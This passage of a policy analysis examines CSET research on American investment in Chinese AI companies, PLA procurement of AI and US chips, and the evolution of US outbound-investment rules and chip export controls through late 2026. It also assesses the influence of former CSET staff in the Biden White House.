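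In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, although the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that a six-month lag could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. The gap in computing power is much wider. By Luong's figures for 2025, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, and four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion.

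### Two congressional papers in 2026

*Two Loops*, which Luong wrote for the commission in March 2026, takes the Tsinghua figures from *China's Embodied AI* and cites it for the claim that many Chinese researchers see work in the physical world as a likely route to AGI. It relies on another CSET study for information on academics' use of open models, and on CSET's translations of several Chinese policies. Luong also reaches a similar conclusion, that American companies and policymakers have prepared for only one route to advanced AI.

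Her main argument, which goes further than CSET's, is that two cycles strengthen each other. In the first, Chinese companies release open models, developers everywhere adapt them, and the improvements spread. In the second, Chinese factories and robots use these models and produce data that make the models better. She has plenty of evidence for the first cycle, including more than 100,000 models that developers have adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family, but less for the second. Her main example of the second is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection saves about $140,000 a year, which shows that the system is useful but not that Chinese models are improving as a result.

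This is clear evidence that CSET's research reached a congressional body, but it did so through Luong, who used to work at CSET. The paper carries a notice that its publication doesn't imply the commission's endorsement.

The House report of November 2026 came from a seven-month investigation by the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party into American companies that use Chinese open models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the committees concentrated on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The two chairmen list their main evidence as company documents, classified briefings, closed meetings with officials, industry and academics, and a joint advisory from three American security agencies. CSET is not on that list. Its findings could still have reached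 the committees through the academics or the public research they consulted, but nothing in the chairmen's account shows that they did.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

In CSET's *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong used Crunchbase, a commercial database of investment deals, to identify American investors in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. According to their summary, 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 per cent of the 2,299 deals in the data. The venture capital firm GGV Capital took part in 43, as the South China Morning Post reported, followed by the investment arms of two chipmakers, Qualcomm with 13 and Intel with 11.

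The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 per cent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. The $40.2 billion includes money from non-American investors, because Crunchbase usually gives only the total for a deal and not what each investor paid. In 2021, for example, Goldman Sachs and 14 other investors put $700 million into the Chinese AI company 4Paradigm. Weinstein and Luong's method counts the whole $700 million if even one of the investors was American. Goldman's part would have been about $47 million if all 15 had paid the same, but the actual amount is not known outside the deal. The American share of the $40.2 billion could therefore be anywhere from a small fraction to most of it.

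The two percentages probably differ so much because deals with an American investor were larger. They raised about $100 million on average, compared with about $37 million for the others. Americans may have picked the more promising companies, or large deals may have had more investors and so a better chance of including an American.

Weinstein and Luong thought American investors' money mattered less than the advice, contacts and reputation they may also offer a company at an early stage. Venture capital deals, often in very young companies, made up 91 per cent of the American total. In an interview for KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, Weinstein stressed that these companies had no finished product and that a well-known backer could attract other investors. After Intel's investment arm backed one Chinese AI chip company, a state-backed fund from Zhuhai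 invested as well. The argument is plausible, but this one example doesn't establish that the fund invested because Intel had.

Their recommendations were cautious. They wanted the government to define its aims and run a pilot programme to collect better data before regulating much. But they also proposed that the Treasury expand its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy, to include private companies that attract venture capital. They also wanted a way to stop American investment in companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

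### From executive order to law

President Biden signed an executive order on 9 August 2023 directing the Treasury to restrict some American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Depending on the technology, investors would have to notify the government of a deal or be barred from making it. In its first outline of the rules, the Treasury proposed to ban investment in companies developing AI "designed to be exclusively used" for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes.

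Luong and Weinstein tested the outline on real and invented deals in a CSET post that October. They thought a new investment in 4Paradigm would probably be illegal, because the PLA had given the company a contract in 2020. An investment in Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars and had no clear military ties, would probably only require notification. They used Alibaba to show a gap in the outline, which would cover a parent company only if the relevant subsidiary made up more than half of its business on one of several measures. Alibaba's cloud division brought in 9 per cent of its revenue.

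The word "exclusively" was a bigger problem, and the post was too confident about it. 4Paradigm sells similar software to civilian and military customers, so its lawyers could have argued that none of it was exclusively military. Luong made this point herself in her 2024 testimony, using 4Paradigm as her example. By then she and Weinstein had asked the Treasury to change the wording, in a joint comment with researchers from two other think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Atlantic Council. *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues, 2023) also asked for a list of barred companies and for restrictions on investment in the most advanced AI models, defined by technical thresholds.

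Luong favored a list for practical reasons: officials would not have to decide which AI systems were military, and all investors would get the same answer. Under a vaguer rule, a careful investor might turn down a deal that a careless one accepted. But a list can include only companies that officials already know about, and in CSET's data most American deals were at the venture capital stage, before many companies have attracted official attention. In *Statement for the Record*, Bauerle Danzman (2024) recommended rules based on sectors, with lists used "judiciously", although she had signed the joint comment.

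The U.S. Department of the Treasury published a full proposal in 2024, and CNAS (2024) responded with a comment that built on the joint one. The final rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

| Question | What CSET's researchers proposed | The final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Cover AI intended "entirely or in part" for military, intelligence or surveillance use | Bans investment if the AI is designed exclusively for such use, or if the company intends it for such use |
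| Advanced models | Add technical thresholds | Bans investment above 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and requires notification above 10²³ |
| Named companies | Expand the military-industrial list and bar investment in companies on the Entity List | Uses existing lists, and bans a deal with a listed company only if the company also works in a covered technology |

The Treasury moved towards the joint comment on the first two points and partly on the third. Its rule is still based mainly on technology, but being on a list turns a deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report into a prohibited one. This doesn't show that CSET caused the changes, since many others commented and two other think tanks had signed the same document.

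The rule also arrived after much of the money had gone. Wang reports that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, and the executive order came only in August of that last year. (These figures also count the full value of shared deals.)

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act. The law extends the restrictions to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to other countries such as Russia and Iran, and it gives the Treasury 450 days to write new rules. It also allows the Treasury to publish a database of companies covered by the restrictions. This is closer to what Luong wanted, but the database need not be complete, so investors still have to find out for themselves whether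 a Chinese company missing from it works for the military.

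## Chinese military purchasing and the debate over chip exports

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many of its purchases online for companies to bid on. CSET's researchers have used these notices to study what AI the PLA is trying to buy, who sells it, and whether the US government can keep American chips out of those systems. Their advice on chips is particularly important because several people from CSET held White House jobs while the government was preparing its main chip export controls.

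### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernisation. Its origins go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. Xi wants the PLA to have access to civilian technology and the arms makers to face more competition. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the results of the purchasing reforms as mixed. It also notes that Chinese leaders now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public, although their goals seem to be the same.

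The policy matters for AI because commercial laboratories, not arms makers, develop China's most capable models. A military unit that wants this technology has to find companies that may never have sold to the armed forces, and it can reach them by posting a public notice.

### How the notices become evidence

A request for proposal describes what a unit wants, often in technical detail, but doesn't show whether anyone supplied it. An award notice names the winner and often the price, but usually gives less detail about the product, and neither document shows that the product worked.

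McFaul and colleagues used award notices from 2023 and 2024, which they identified with keyword searches and an LLM. They included a notice if the purchase supported "AI-enabled or autonomous technologies", a broad category that includes drones, virtual reality and data systems. Other LLMs extracted the bidders, winners and prices, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. This gave them 2,857 notices and 1,560 winners. They looked up every organisation that had won at least twice, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary's website identified the parent. That left 338 repeat winners.

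The PLA does not publish its secret purchases, so nobody can say how typical these contracts are.

### What the PLA spends on AI

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examines more than 66,000 purchasing records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It identifies 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and calculates that AI made up 1.9 per cent of the public contracts awarded between April and November. It estimates that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

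The published prices in the 2025 study add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. This is much lower than the $1.6 billion figure, but it includes only the prices the PLA chose to publish, while the $1.6 billion is an estimate of all its AI spending. Of the 2,857 notices, 767 give no price, and some contracts from the first four months of 2023 are missing from the data. If the contracts without prices were as large on average as the others, the total would be about $730 million, still less than $400 million a year.

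Unpublished purchases would have to make up the rest of the difference, and they could well be large. McFaul and colleagues point out that companies compete for small public contracts partly because these can lead to invitation-only or unadvertised ones. The lower total therefore neither refutes nor supports the earlier estimate. That estimate also has a weakness, because AI's share of the PLA's public contracts doesn't reliably indicate its share of spending. If both shares were 1.9 per cent, $1.6 billion would imply total purchases of about $84 billion, which isn't absurd for a country with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars.

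The notices are better evidence of a trend. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent, which is close to the increase divided by the later figure.) The published value rose by 12.5 per cent. Two eight-month periods are limited evidence, and the PLA may have been publishing a larger share of its purchases as well as making more of them.

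### Who sells to the PLA

Most of the 273 suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* were private technology companies founded after 2010. Only 8 per cent of the suppliers, about 22, appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. In the 2025 study, 243 of the 338 repeat winners, or 72 per cent, were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these were founded after 2010.

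Most of the money went to the older suppliers, despite the apparent success of military-civil fusion. Among the repeat winners, state-owned enterprises received $242.9 million in contracts with published prices, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned enterprise and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The military electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

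The 72 per cent figure also partly reflects the counting rules. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of subsidiaries, but it counts as one winner, just as a small software company does. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had 44 affiliates bidding for contracts, also counts as one. A company that doesn't report state ownership may still have state investors, as many companies backed by guidance funds do. McFaul and colleagues say that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

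The PLA seems to rely on its established suppliers for larger jobs and on newer companies for many small purchases. McFaul and colleagues don't claim that military-civil fusion caused this pattern. But the pattern creates a problem for American officials, because a list of known military companies will miss most of the small sellers.

### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. Units asked for software to help commanders choose targets, systems to detect American ships and submarines, and tools to make and recognise deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA is especially interested in software that supports decisions because it sees weaknesses in its officers.

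Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They chose not to count the requests by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a striking example is typical. Outsiders can't easily check the examples, because the original notices are no longer online and the researchers left out references to them due to their sensitivity. By contrast, CSET published the raw contract data behind the 2021 study.

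Chinese experts are less confident than the wish list might suggest. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts who wrote them worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and networks, weak testing, and systems that commanders could not trust. Some may have exaggerated the problems to win funding for their own fields. The two studies are still broadly consistent, since militaries often request capabilities they do not yet have.

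### American chips in military contracts

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 contracts from 2020 that involved AI chips. Nearly all of the 97 chips it identified were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi and made in Taiwan or South Korea. It found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. The contracts show that American restrictions on military buyers were not keeping American-designed chips from the PLA, though there are too few of them to show that the PLA had no Chinese chips.

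These restrictions were end-user controls, which depend on who the buyer is. The researchers thought them insufficient because chips are hard to track and many middlemen can supply them. The PLA also often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could legally buy the chips themselves. A complete embargo would have avoided both problems, but the researchers warned that it would alienate America's partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry in the long run. They suggested controls based on the technical features of high-end chips, with the agreement of allies. They also left open whether the government should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all.

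On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted controls of this kind, requiring a licence to export chips above set levels of processing power and data transfer speed to any buyer in China. The rule went further than *Silicon Twist* by also restricting chipmaking equipment, and BIS acted before America's allies had agreed to similar rules. Its purpose was also broader. Shortly before, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, a doctrine that The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces through later policy. Less powerful chips remained legal, so the rule was not an embargo. The obvious weakness of controls based on features is that companies can design chips that fall just below the limits, as Nvidia soon did for China.

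### The case for limiting China's computing power

In April 2026, before a House committee discussed several bills on chip exports, McFaul and Bresnick argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that more access to advanced American chips would probably strengthen the PLA. ("Compute" means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models.) They described two ways this could happen.

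The Chinese military seeks advanced American chips partly through direct purchase. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are subject to American export controls, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

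The second way is through commercial models. PLA units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, many of which trained their models on American-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. Another wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training system for cyberattacks. McFaul and Bresnick reason that if chip limits slow these companies down, the limits will also slow the PLA.

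Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but McFaul and Bresnick's evidence partly supports him, since many of the notices require domestic technology. The requests for Nvidia chips by name show that his claim is too sweeping. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that these requests don't show how much the PLA uses such chips. Nor do they show that the PLA received the chips it requested.

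The quantities are also very small. Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers, enough to run or adapt a medium-sized model but far too few to train a leading one. National export controls are unlikely to stop a laboratory from obtaining two servers. The direct purchases are therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants, but a fairly weak argument for restricting chip sales to the whole country.

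The argument about commercial models is stronger, but it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that chip limits slow Chinese companies. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the race would be "much tighter" without the controls, because China has the engineers, power and capital and lacks only the hardware. His claim is plausible given how far China trails in computing power, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

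The other assumption is that a delay would matter to the PLA. For translation or drafting documents, a year-old model may be good enough, and the PLA can already download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to use "DeepSeek-70B", probably a version DeepSeek built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. New chip limits can't cut off the PLA's access to any of these models. For cyberattacks, where newer models are much more capable, a delay of several months could matter a good deal.

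CSET's researchers have become more confident about restricting chips since 2022, and they have widened their target. *Silicon Twist* focused on keeping chips from the PLA and expressed uncertainty about whether this was worth attempting. McFaul and Bresnick want to limit advanced computing power for China in general, arguing that "inaction risks far graver consequences" than the costs to industry. Probasco and colleagues likewise warned that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. But the reasoning has changed less than the tone. The 2022 study already found that the PLA gets AI through civilian suppliers, which makes it hard to restrict the military without restricting those companies too. McFaul and Bresnick do not endorse a particular bill or call for an embargo on all chips, so they haven't contradicted the earlier warning.

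### Export policy in late 2026

American policy has since both tightened and loosened. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. In January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began to judge each case separately. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

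On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved 879,868. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

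Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records, dated May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also limiting purchases. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that Beijing had let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of the chips they were allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

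One condition for a licence is that the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers. This is a form of end-user control, which *Silicon Twist* had judged insufficient. Whether Alibaba passes on the chips matters little if the PLA can hire the company or use its models.

In November BIS (2026) announced a rule to close another gap in the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the controls on physical shipments did not clearly cover. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, so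 the rule targets companies that train large models, not a unit that needs sixteen chips. Exporters also need licences for shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Congress may go further. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House has passed a bill on remote access. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a measure that would let Congress review chip sales to China. Trump and Xi did not settle the dispute when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

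### CSET's people in the Biden White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Saif Khan, who had written CSET studies calling for controls on chip technology, joined the National Security Council in April 2021 as director for technology and national security. Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, was also on the council's staff. Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

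Critics on the left and the right have objected to this network. Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) that "longtermists" had been key players in the October 2022 controls. Longtermists believe that protecting people in the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks, and many fear an AI catastrophe. Davis thought this fear was leading them to push America into a dangerous confrontation with China. He repeated the charge in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024). Most of his evidence is that people connected to the network held relevant jobs and had already recommended similar policies.

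Critics on the right object to CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all of CSET's early funding, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI specialists on loan to the government might be serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethical rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

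The timing doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic's interests drove the policy. Matheny called for controls on chipmaking equipment before a House committee in September 2020, months before Anthropic raised its first funding. More plausibly, Open Philanthropy chose people who already shared its concerns about AI and gave them the means to become influential. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often work this way, and that ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's views.

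The controls also had many supporters outside this network. Both parties in Congress welcomed them, and Republicans wanted more. But the officials' accounts suggest that people from CSET mattered. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest actions before ChatGPT drew the world's attention to AI. He gave Chhabra and Khan "tremendous credit" for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, though he described it as a supply chain policy separate from the export controls. The news site Semafor has called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the controls.

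Former CSET staff therefore probably helped shape the rule, but it is much less clear that CSET's purchasing studies did. *Silicon Twist*, the study closest to the rule, came out in June 2022, only four months before it. By then Khan had been on the National Security Council for more than a year, and he had argued for chip controls before that, at CSET.
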